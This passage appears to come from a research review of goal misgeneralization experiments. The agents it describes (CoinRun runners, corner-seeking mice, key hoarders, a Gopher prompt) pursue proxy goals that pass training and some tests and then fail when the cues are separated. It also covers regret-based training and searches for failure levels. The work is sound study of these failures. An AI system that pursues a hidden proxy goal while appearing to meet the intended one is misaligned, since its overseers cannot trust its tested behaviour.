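Langosco and colleagues needed a different change to do that, so they let the agent walk through the end wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back. The trained agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. This fits "move right" and rules out "go to the wall" as a description of its behaviour. It doesn't rule out "get as far as possible from the start", which would also take the agent to the right. Langosco and colleagues accept that other objectives might explain what their agents did, and say that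 showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes.

The same difficulty arises when an agent passes the test. An agent that went to the coin wherever it was might be seeking any shiny object. If it ignored a shiny gem, it might still be seeking anything round, and so on.

No finite set of tests can end this process as long as some levels remain untried. For any collection of training and test mazes, the goal "reach the cheese in these mazes, and the corner in all others" fits perfect behaviour in every maze of the collection but fails in every other solvable maze where the cheese is away from the corner. Trying all the mazes isn't feasible, because a 13-by-13 grid where any square may hold a wall has more than $10^{50}$ arrangements of walls alone.

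Nobody expects a network to learn such a contrived goal, but that expectation comes from assumptions about how networks learn, not from the test results. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn a proxy if the proxy depends on simpler features than the intended goal does or is rewarded more often. This gives testers some guidance about which alternative goals to distinguish from the intended one first.

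### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It tries to infer from an agent's behaviour what reward function the agent is maximizing, but more than one reward function always fits. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes between the reasons for this.

Some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is equal everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observation. Amin and Singh call both cases *representational unidentifiability* and argue that it is superficial.

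*Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments that the researcher has tried. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. The agent may get a reward only at $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. Moving the walls can show which is true. In one new layout, the agent's route shows that $y$ is rewarding, and in another, the agent prefers $y$ when $y$ is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11.

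In symbols, let $K(E,\pi)$ be the set of reward functions for which the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $E$. After experiments in several environments, the remaining candidates are those that fit all of them:

$$K = \bigcap_i K(E^i, \pi^i).$$

A new environment is informative only if it rules out at least one goal in this set. Another maze with the cheese in the corner rules out neither the cheese goal nor the corner goal, so a thousand such mazes are no better than one at separating them.

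Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over how actions lead from state to state can estimate the rewards of $d$ states to within $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1, using a number of environments that grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and halves the list of candidates for the best state in each round. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the state's reward.

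The theorem is consistent with the argument that no finite set of tests excludes every proxy, because it considers far fewer possible goals. It assumes a fixed set of states, each with one reward that stays the same in every environment, which excludes goals such as "cheese in these mazes, the corner in all others". The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in whatever environment the experimenter invents. A trained network may get lost in an unfamiliar maze, and an experimenter using this method would then mistake its errors for preferences.

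Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An algorithm chose each new maze by estimating which one would rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent did. After 25 mazes, its largest error for any square averaged 0.27. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random had an error of 0.97, about enough to miss one of the smaller rewards, and seemed to have stopped improving. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5. The simulation assumed that agents planned perfectly and that the experimenter saw what they would do in every square. Even so, the comparison supports choosing test levels deliberately over drawing more of them at random.

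Langosco and colleagues connect this work to goal misgeneralization, which they say can arise when an agent's goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior only in situations the agent doesn't meet until test time.

### Goals that training cannot separate

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the extreme case, in which training contains no separating situation at all. The earlier description of goal-environment ambiguity can now be put in symbols. If $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of training distributions, and $U$ and $\tilde{U}$ are the intended and unintended goals, training is ambiguous between them when

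$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{S}.$$

This condition is stricter than the one for a non-distinguishing level, which requires only that the best policies for the proxy are among the best for the intended goal. The maze with walled-off cheese meets only the weaker condition. It is non-distinguishing because no policy can do badly there on the cheese goal. But the two goals have different best policies, since only the corner goal gives the mouse a reason to go to the corner. If a mouse went straight to the corner in many such mazes, its behavior would suggest to the tester that it had learned the corner goal, even though its return could not show this.

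The impossibility result also requires the two goals to be *substantially divergent*. The paper uses this term when, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{U}$ scores much lower on $U$ than the best policy does. This is the stricter condition that the mouse's tester needed.

The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ perfectly everywhere. Because training is ambiguous, this agent also behaves perfectly by the standard of $U$ throughout training, so a method that may output any fully capable agent may output this one. Under the other distribution, the agent does very badly by $U$. By the same reasoning, an agent with the wrong goal can pass every held-out level if those levels are as ambiguous as the training levels.

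The theorem assumes that the training method is *indifferent*, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce either agent. It does not apply if they have good reason to think their method favours the intended goal. The ambiguity must also be exact, so the cheese goal and the corner goal must have the same best policies in training. This fails if even one training maze in a thousand has reachable cheese outside the corner, because a method that found a perfectly optimal policy would have to learn to fetch that cheese. Real training only gets close to the optimum, and the rarity calculation showed that a corner-seeker is within 0.001 of perfect when such mazes are this rare. The definitions with $\alpha$ and $C$ cover this more realistic case.

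Some situations would tell two goals apart, but testers struggle to use them. The paper gives the example of an AI system trained to predict whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the system could be learning to predict either correctness or the engineer's opinion. Only code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot would separate the two. The engineer couldn't score that test, so someone would have to plant the faults and keep a record of them.

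### Uncertainty about what an agent believes

An agent's behaviour in a new environment depends on both what it wants and how it expects the environment to work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that uncertainty about these expectations can make the agent's behaviour unpredictable even when observers know its goal. They assume that the agent picks the best action according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment.

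Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. In training, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. The system is then deployed with patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training but differ for these new patients. In the first model, B works for 80% of them and A for 20%, while in the second, A works for 80% and B for 40%. An observer can't tell which model the system has learned, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose, even though its goal is known and hasn't changed.

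When the change sets known variables to known values, observers can sometimes rule out at least one action, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when they can. The condition is easier to meet if those values were common in training, and observations from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But if the agent knows only that some part of its environment has changed, and not how, its past behaviour doesn't let observers rule out any action.

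The same is true if the agent pursues an unknown proxy and observers assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the goal they can measure. If they do assume some relationship, they can recover some information. For example, if the system's own notion of health agrees with a medical test at least 90% of the time when the test indicates health, observers can show that the system's estimate of B's advantage over A, on a scale from −1 to 1, is at least −0.64. The lower limit would be −0.4 with a known goal and −1 with no assumption. None of these limits is above zero, so none rules out A.

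In a held-out test, an odd choice may therefore come from an old belief rather than a wrong goal. Suppose the warehouse robot can't see the parcel from where it starts. It may drive to the red door because every parcel it has fetched was there, which is a sensible way to look for one. The designers could put the parcel in plain view from the start so that the robot doesn't have to guess where it is. They could also watch what the robot does when it reaches the door and finds no parcel. It has a reason to search elsewhere if its goal is to fetch parcels, but not if its goal is to reach red doors.

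## What have agents done when the cues were separated?

The founding demonstrations come from two 2022 papers. Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments with altered Procgen games, and Shah and colleagues added examples from grid worlds, a 3D simulator and a language model. In most of these experiments, the researchers trained an agent where two cues went together, then separated the cues and watched which one it followed. Apart from the language model, the agents are small. The network that played the mazes has 3.5 million parameters, and one training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

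### CoinRun with the coin moved

The agents in the Procgen experiments chose actions based on the pixels on the screen and had no memory of earlier frames. Each agent normally trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. These levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but not in the cue under study.

During training, the coin was always by the wall at the right-hand end of the level. For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved it to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same. Langosco and colleagues describe the proxy goal as "move right" and call it a *directional proxy*.

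The critic, a part of the same network, had learned a different proxy. It estimates future reward and guides the training of the "actor", the part that picks the actions. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a *location proxy*, the place where the coin used to be, while the actor kept running right even when it could pass through the end wall.

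### The invisible-coin baseline

An agent that only runs to the right will still collect some coins, because a randomly placed coin is sometimes in its way. Its success rate alone could be mistaken for evidence that it was seeking coins. Comparing it with an agent that acts at random doesn't correct for this, since a random agent rarely gets far into a level. The useful comparison is with an equally skilled agent that can't see the coin, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin.

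Suppose an agent collects the visible coin in a share $s$ of levels and would hit an invisible coin in a share $h$. If $q$ is the share of the remaining levels in which seeing the coin leads the agent to collect it, then

$$s = h + q(1-h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{s-h}{1-h}.$$

For example, if the rates were 40% for visible coins and 35% for invisible ones, $q$ would be about 8%. Someone who looked only at the 40% would greatly overestimate how often the agent sought coins.

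Langosco and colleagues found that even the agent trained with every coin at the end missed visible coins less often than expected from the baseline, so the coin seems to have had some effect on it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. Across ten random seeds with 1,000 episodes each, their agent earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. Both papers found that the coin mattered little, though they differ slightly on whether it mattered at all. These agents had never seen the coin anywhere else during training, and moving it in even 2% of the training levels greatly improved performance.

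### The maze with the cheese moved

Following an idea of Hubinger's, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in generated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then put the cheese in random places. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner, another location proxy.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these agents, placing the cheese in a larger region for each one, from the single corner square up to the top-right 15 by 15 squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later examined the released networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The two agents trained with the smallest regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares, which fits the original description.

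The agent trained on the 5-by-5 region was harder to describe. Mini and colleagues ran it in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the agent had to choose, at some fork, between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so an agent heading straight for the corner couldn't reach the cheese by accident. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, went to the corner in others, and reached neither in a few.

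The agent's choices were partly predictable: a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close to the fork or the corner. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, even though the mouse has to walk around the walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. The agent fetched the cheese in most of the mazes that offered a choice, so it would be misleading to say only that it learned to seek the corner.

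### The yellow line, the red line and the yellow gem

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. They then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. They call this *observation ambiguity*, because colour and shape had both identified the goal in training. The result counts as misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things.

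Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the test often hides the objects from the agent, because the game shrinks its picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent gets it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. If those chances were independent, an agent with no preference that went to whatever it could see would reach the gem in about 65% of mazes. The reported 89% is well above that, so the preference was probably real, but it was weaker than it appeared.

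They then rebuilt the experiment with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In their own version of the invisible-coin baseline, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for that object.

In the first batch of 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, most had a strong preference for the yellow gem over the red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many preferred the line to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the image stores colour. Yellow is a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and the choice is arbitrary. An agent that relied on green would go to a green line, while one that relied on red would go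 to the yellow gem. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for only a little over half the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, so this explanation is incomplete.

In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on a single coloured shape tended to pursue new objects that shared its shape more than ones that shared its colour. The 2022 result therefore doesn't establish that such agents generally favour colour over shape.

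### More keys than chests

Keys and Chests tests a proxy goal that only roughly matches the intended goal during training, whereas the proxies in the other experiments by Langosco and colleagues matched perfectly. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching, but the test mazes reversed that ratio, so half the keys were useless.

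The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an *instrumental goal*, because keys are only useful for opening chests. They suggest that the agent may have learned this goal because keys turn up more often than rewards do. They describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

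### When the episode runs longer

A test can also separate two goals without moving or recolouring anything. Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 for hitting a monster. If it is carrying a shield, hitting a monster destroys both the monster and the shield, with no penalty. The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, then on apples.

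Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes and others on 200-step episodes, then tested them all for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent could do well in the short episodes either by always preferring shields or by preferring them only when it needed them. In longer episodes, trained agents often destroy all the monsters. When this happened, the agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and they gathered fewer apples than the agents trained on long episodes. Their behaviour fell somewhere between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

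The test changed the episode length, and the agents' own success against the monsters put them in an unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues also point out that the training rewards were enough to tell the goals apart, because the agents sometimes ate apples and were rewarded for it, but were never rewarded for a shield. Preferring shields lost them little reward in training because the episodes were short.

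Tree Gridworld, from the same paper, has no separate test phase. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops and keeps learning in a world that never resets. The chance that a new tree appears at each step is about 0.29 when nine of the ten trees remain, but one in a million when none do. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same behavior. Once it was skilled enough to make trees scarce, it cut down every tree in most of its 256 copies of the world, and then got almost no reward for a long time before learning to leave some standing.

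### A partner that goes the wrong way

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) describe how they trained the agent that followed a misleading partner around the coloured spheres. They built it to learn from demonstrations, not to show goal misgeneralization. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the first sphere it enters, whichever it is, and for each correct one after that, and a reward of −1 for a wrong one. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being right. The partner bots in training knew the order and were nearly perfect, so following them was much safer than guessing. They also left partway through some episodes, which taught the agent to remember the route.

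The held-out factor is the partner's reliability. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that if the partner demonstrated a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route alone. They list this as a case of "objective misgeneralisation" and call it unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect partners. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes an episode where the partner started correctly and went wrong halfway through. The agent kept following, although it had just experienced the reward for a correct route. Shah and colleagues tested a partner that was wrong from the start, repeating the test over 100 random seeds.

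This example may not fully meet Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that the agent be capable of the intended task. When the agent had no partner in the episode that Bhoopchand and colleagues plot, it couldn't solve the task. It may never have learned to find the order by itself, in which case part of the failure comes from a missing skill. That wouldn't explain all of it, because the agent could have avoided most of the penalties by standing still.

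### "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, which is much larger than the other systems. Without training it further, they gave it a prompt with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by asking the user for each unknown value and then giving the answer. All ten examples had exactly two unknowns.

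The test expressions had between zero and three unknowns, with 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. With one or three unknowns, the model generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. With none, it tended to ask a pointless question first. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it answered 8. The examples didn't settle what to do when there were no unknowns, but the instructions did, since they stated that the computer provides the value once it knows all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

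The harm here is trivial, but the case shows that a few examples that all share an accidental feature can produce the effect, even without rewards or updates to a network's parameters.

### What the tests have in common

The researchers changed one thing in each test and tried to keep the required skills the same. Moving the coin in CoinRun, for example, doesn't change the jumping and dodging required. In a conference presentation, Langosco and colleagues describe altering the contrast of the CoinRun image instead. That corrupts what the agent sees, so they class the resulting failure as one of capability.

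| Test | What changed | Skills needed before and after | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Position of the coin | Jumping, avoiding enemies | Designed |
| Corner maze | Position of the cheese | Finding a path | Designed |
| Line and gem | Which colour goes with which shape | Finding a path | Designed |
| Keys and Chests | Ratio of keys to chests | Finding a path, using keys | Designed |
| Monster Gridworld | Length of the episode | Dodging monsters, collecting objects | Designed |
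| Misleading partner | Route the partner takes | Crossing terrain | Found |
| Expressions | Number of unknowns | Arithmetic, asking questions | Designed |

The misleading partner case fits this pattern least well because responding correctly also required exploration, which the agent had rarely needed with a reliable partner. Shah and colleagues describe another case, InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting, as found "in the wild", but they are unsure whether it counts as goal misgeneralization.

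### Why these results don't give a failure rate

In nearly all the designed tests, someone had guessed the proxy before building the environment. Langosco and colleagues state which goal they expected in each of their four experiments, and they took Keys and Chests from a 2019 proposal that had predicted an agent would hoard keys. Later work has also chosen the proxy in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes encoding the dish redundantly in the agent's observations for the maze with cheese and a dish, which encouraged the agent to learn the proxy and produced a clearer case.

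Designing a test to separate the cues is a reasonable way to show that a failure can happen. One CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal. But the 89% in the gem experiment is a rate for one agent in one kind of maze, which the researchers chose because they expected colour and shape to conflict there. It doesn't indicate how often agents trained for other purposes learn a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues make the same point about the examples they designed. The partner-following agent doesn't provide a rate either, because it was reported without a count of the agents that showed no problem in similar tests.

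The number of training runs also matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, changing only the random seed. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trained five agents would almost certainly have missed this behaviour, and one who happened to train only that agent might have thought it was typical.

Shah and colleagues propose measuring the rate directly, by listing features that stayed fixed in training, varying each one at test time and counting how many of the changes expose a wrong goal. Brown and Young came closer to this than the 2022 experiments did. They tested every agent on every possible pair of their 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, so they didn't have to guess which pairs would expose a wrong goal. But they varied only colour and shape,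 and all their agents were looking for objects in the same small mazes.

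## How does training history change the goal that appears in held-out environments?

Most of the agents described so far trained on levels where the cue and the reward always appeared together. Designers can also include levels that separate the two, or train an agent on one goal and then on another. Both choices affect what the agent pursues in levels it has never seen.

### Mixing in a few separating levels

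Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often they placed the coin randomly during training instead of by the end wall. They counted how often each agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it missed the coin and ran to the end on levels with randomly placed coins. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced those misses, and moving it more often reduced them further. If these agents trained on the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

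In the maze game, widening the region that held the cheese during training helped much more slowly. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect proxy for the cheese. With a 5 by 5 region, for instance, the cheese is outside the corner square in most training mazes.

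This is probably because the two training mixes penalized different rules. When the coin can be anywhere, training penalizes every rule based on where coins usually are. Keeping the cheese within a 5-by-5 region penalizes "go to the corner square" but hardly penalizes "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese". A mouse following the second rule would do well in every training maze but fail when the cheese was at the bottom left.

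### How rare is too rare?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, measured how rare separating levels can be before training goes wrong. It used three grid games: the corner maze, the dish maze, and Keys and Chests. In the dish maze, the cheese usually lies on the dish during training. In Keys and Chests, most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

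Ordinary training draws levels at random from a fixed mix, a method called *domain randomization*. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels, those where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward, from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also tried a mix with no distinguishing levels and one with only distinguishing levels. Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and each test used 256 distinguishing levels.

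With domain randomization, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels in training to learn the intended goal in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in the dish maze. With smaller shares, they still did well on non-distinguishing levels, but on distinguishing levels they competently went to the corner, took the dish or hoarded keys instead.

These thresholds depend on details of the set-up. In the dish maze, the agent sees six identical grids showing the dish and only one showing the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the six to one, even ordinary training became fairly robust at small values of $\alpha$. Longer training also helped. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the dish-seeking gradually disappeared as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to match what most of the regret-based methods described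 below achieved in 200 million. So the 2% in CoinRun and the 10% in the corner maze don't conflict, and neither can be assumed to be safe for other games.

Whenever $\alpha$ is above zero, the same generator supplies both the rare training levels and the test levels. The individual test levels may be new, but the agent has practised on others of the same kind. Success therefore shows that the agent learned from rare examples, but not which goal it would have formed without them.

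### Average return and worst-case regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved two theorems about rare levels. Both rely on regret, the shortfall between a policy's return on a level and the best return possible there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A mouse that goes to the corner and never touches reachable cheese has a regret close to 1. If walls cut off the cheese, its regret is 0, because no policy could have done better.

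Ordinary training looks for the highest average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of $C$-distinguishing levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that perfectly pursues the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

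$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C,$$

where $\Lambda$ stands for a distribution of levels. In words, training can accept a policy that will fail badly later. The proof constructs one that pursues the proxy everywhere, which, as shown earlier, lowers the average return in training by at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.001$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, the policy is within 0.001 of perfect in training and loses more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem gives no probability that training will actually find such a policy.

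The other theorem replaces the average with the worst case. *Minimax expected regret* means choosing the policy whose largest regret, over every possible distribution of levels, is as small as possible. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon,$$

however rare the distinguishing levels were in the original mix. The argument is short. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution, and the deployment levels are one such distribution.

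With this approach, designers don't have to guess the proxy in advance. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the levels with the highest regret will be ones with cheese away from the corner, even if the designers never thought of corners. But the guarantee depends on the search being able to reach those levels and on the reward being correct in them. If the search finds only levels with lower regret, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the shortfall. It can also weaken if the agent sees only part of each level, because two levels may then look the same but require different actions.

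### Selecting training levels by regret

Nobody can search every level, so practical methods approximate the worst case during training. They belong to a field called *unsupervised environment design*, which *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes as a game between a "teacher" that proposes levels and a "student" that trains on them. One of the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested, robust prioritized level replay, comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). It works as follows:

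1. Sample new levels from the ordinary training mix, and run the current agent in them without updating it.
2. Estimate the agent's regret on each level.
3. Keep the levels with the highest estimates in a store, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments.
4. In other rounds, draw levels from the store, favouring those with high regret. Train the agent on them and update their estimates.

This method can repeat a useful level, but only after the generator has produced one. Another method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training. It makes 12 small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, then estimates the regret again and keeps the edited level if the estimate is high enough. A single maze with cheese away from the corner can therefore lead to many similar mazes. In the main experiments, the edits could not move the cheese, so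 they could produce variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

Both methods need to know the best possible return on a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an exact calculation, which is feasible in such small games, and an estimate that would also work elsewhere. The estimate is

$$\hat{G}(\pi;\theta) = \hat{V}_{\max}(\theta) - \hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta),$$

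the highest return that the agent has ever achieved on the level minus its current average there.

In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods produced cheese-seeking agents when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. In some cases, regret-based training also worked when the cheese in the distinguishing levels was always within a limited square around the corner but could be anywhere in the test levels. This is stronger evidence of generalization than success on test levels like those used in training.

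If the mix contained no distinguishing levels, these methods had none to amplify. But in a variant where edits could move the cheese, ACCEL still filled its store with distinguishing levels. Regret-based selection increased the time for a run in either cheese game from about 40 minutes to about 80, because the program had to play extra episodes to score levels.

Selecting for regret, rather than simply for low return, matters in these methods. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the program seek low returns in the corner maze, usually about 80% of its stored levels had walls cutting off the cheese. Agents trained on those levels did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

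### Why regret estimates failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate of the best possible return. The distinguishing levels have few chests, so an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by luck.

In a level with ten keys and three chests, the best possible return is 3, ignoring the small penalty for delay. An agent that hoards keys might open only one chest in every episode before it runs out of steps. Its best return so far and its average return are then both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. On another level, with many chests, the same agent might open three chests in some episodes and one in others, for an average of 2. That level's estimated regret is 1, so the program replays it instead of the first level, which would have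 corrected the hoarding. ACCEL makes this worse by producing more levels like those it has wrongly favoured.

A regret estimate based on the agent's own record is therefore least reliable when the agent consistently pursues a wrong goal, because the record never shows the higher reward it could have earned. Calculating exact regret avoided this problem in these games, but it required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. A similar calculation would be possible in few realistic environments.

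Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that the usual estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and propose a replacement that performed better. *PACE* (2026) points out that many scores depend on the network's own predictions of future reward, so errors in those predictions can distort the ranking. It instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the network's parameters.

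Another option is to select levels by *learnability*, defined as $p(1-p)$ for an agent that succeeds with probability $p$. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) does this, citing evidence that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. Learnability is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, which makes sense for teaching a skill but looks less suitable for correcting a goal. If a corner-seeking mouse never reaches the cheese in some maze, $p = 0$ and the maze scores 0, the same as one it always solves. This method would prioritize the maze only after the mouse had begun to reach the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

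### Searching for test levels

The same kind of search can be run on a trained agent, with the levels it finds used for testing instead of training. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes the simplest version, in which a program chooses starting conditions, runs the agent and stops at the first catastrophic failure. To find a failure in fewer episodes than random sampling would need, the program can learn which starting conditions to try from failures recorded during training.

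Such searches have found failures in agents with good average scores. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues adjusted the structure of 3D mazes to make navigation agents fail. The agents performed at human level on average, but the search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they never reached the goal. Many of these failures also occurred in other agents, including some with quite different networks. Levels found using one agent may therefore be useful for testing others.

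In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied regret to TiZero, a system trained for 45 days to play simulated football. A level here is an arrangement of 20 players and the ball. To estimate regret, the researchers had a reference policy play against TiZero from that arrangement, and compared its result with TiZero's result against a copy of itself. They used 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. If a weak bot scores from a position where TiZero doesn't, TiZero could have done better. This avoids the problem in Keys and Chests, because the evidence of a better return comes from a different policy.

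The search divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. For each cell and each reference policy, it kept the arrangement of players and ball with the highest estimated regret, then shifted them slightly to look for an arrangement with higher regret. Keeping the worst arrangement in every cell prevents the search from returning hundreds of examples of the same weakness. The search found positions near the opponent's goal where TiZero was ineffective, others where TiZero handled the offside rule badly, and some where it scored own goals.

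Each estimate averaged only four repetitions of a game with a good deal of chance in it. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will keep some that were high by chance, so anyone using such levels as tests should rerun them before counting them. High regret also doesn't show the cause of a failure. The offside mistakes could come from a missing skill, and the search doesn't identify a goal that TiZero was pursuing instead. Because the search looks for bad cases, the share of failures among the levels it returns isn't the failure rate in normal use.

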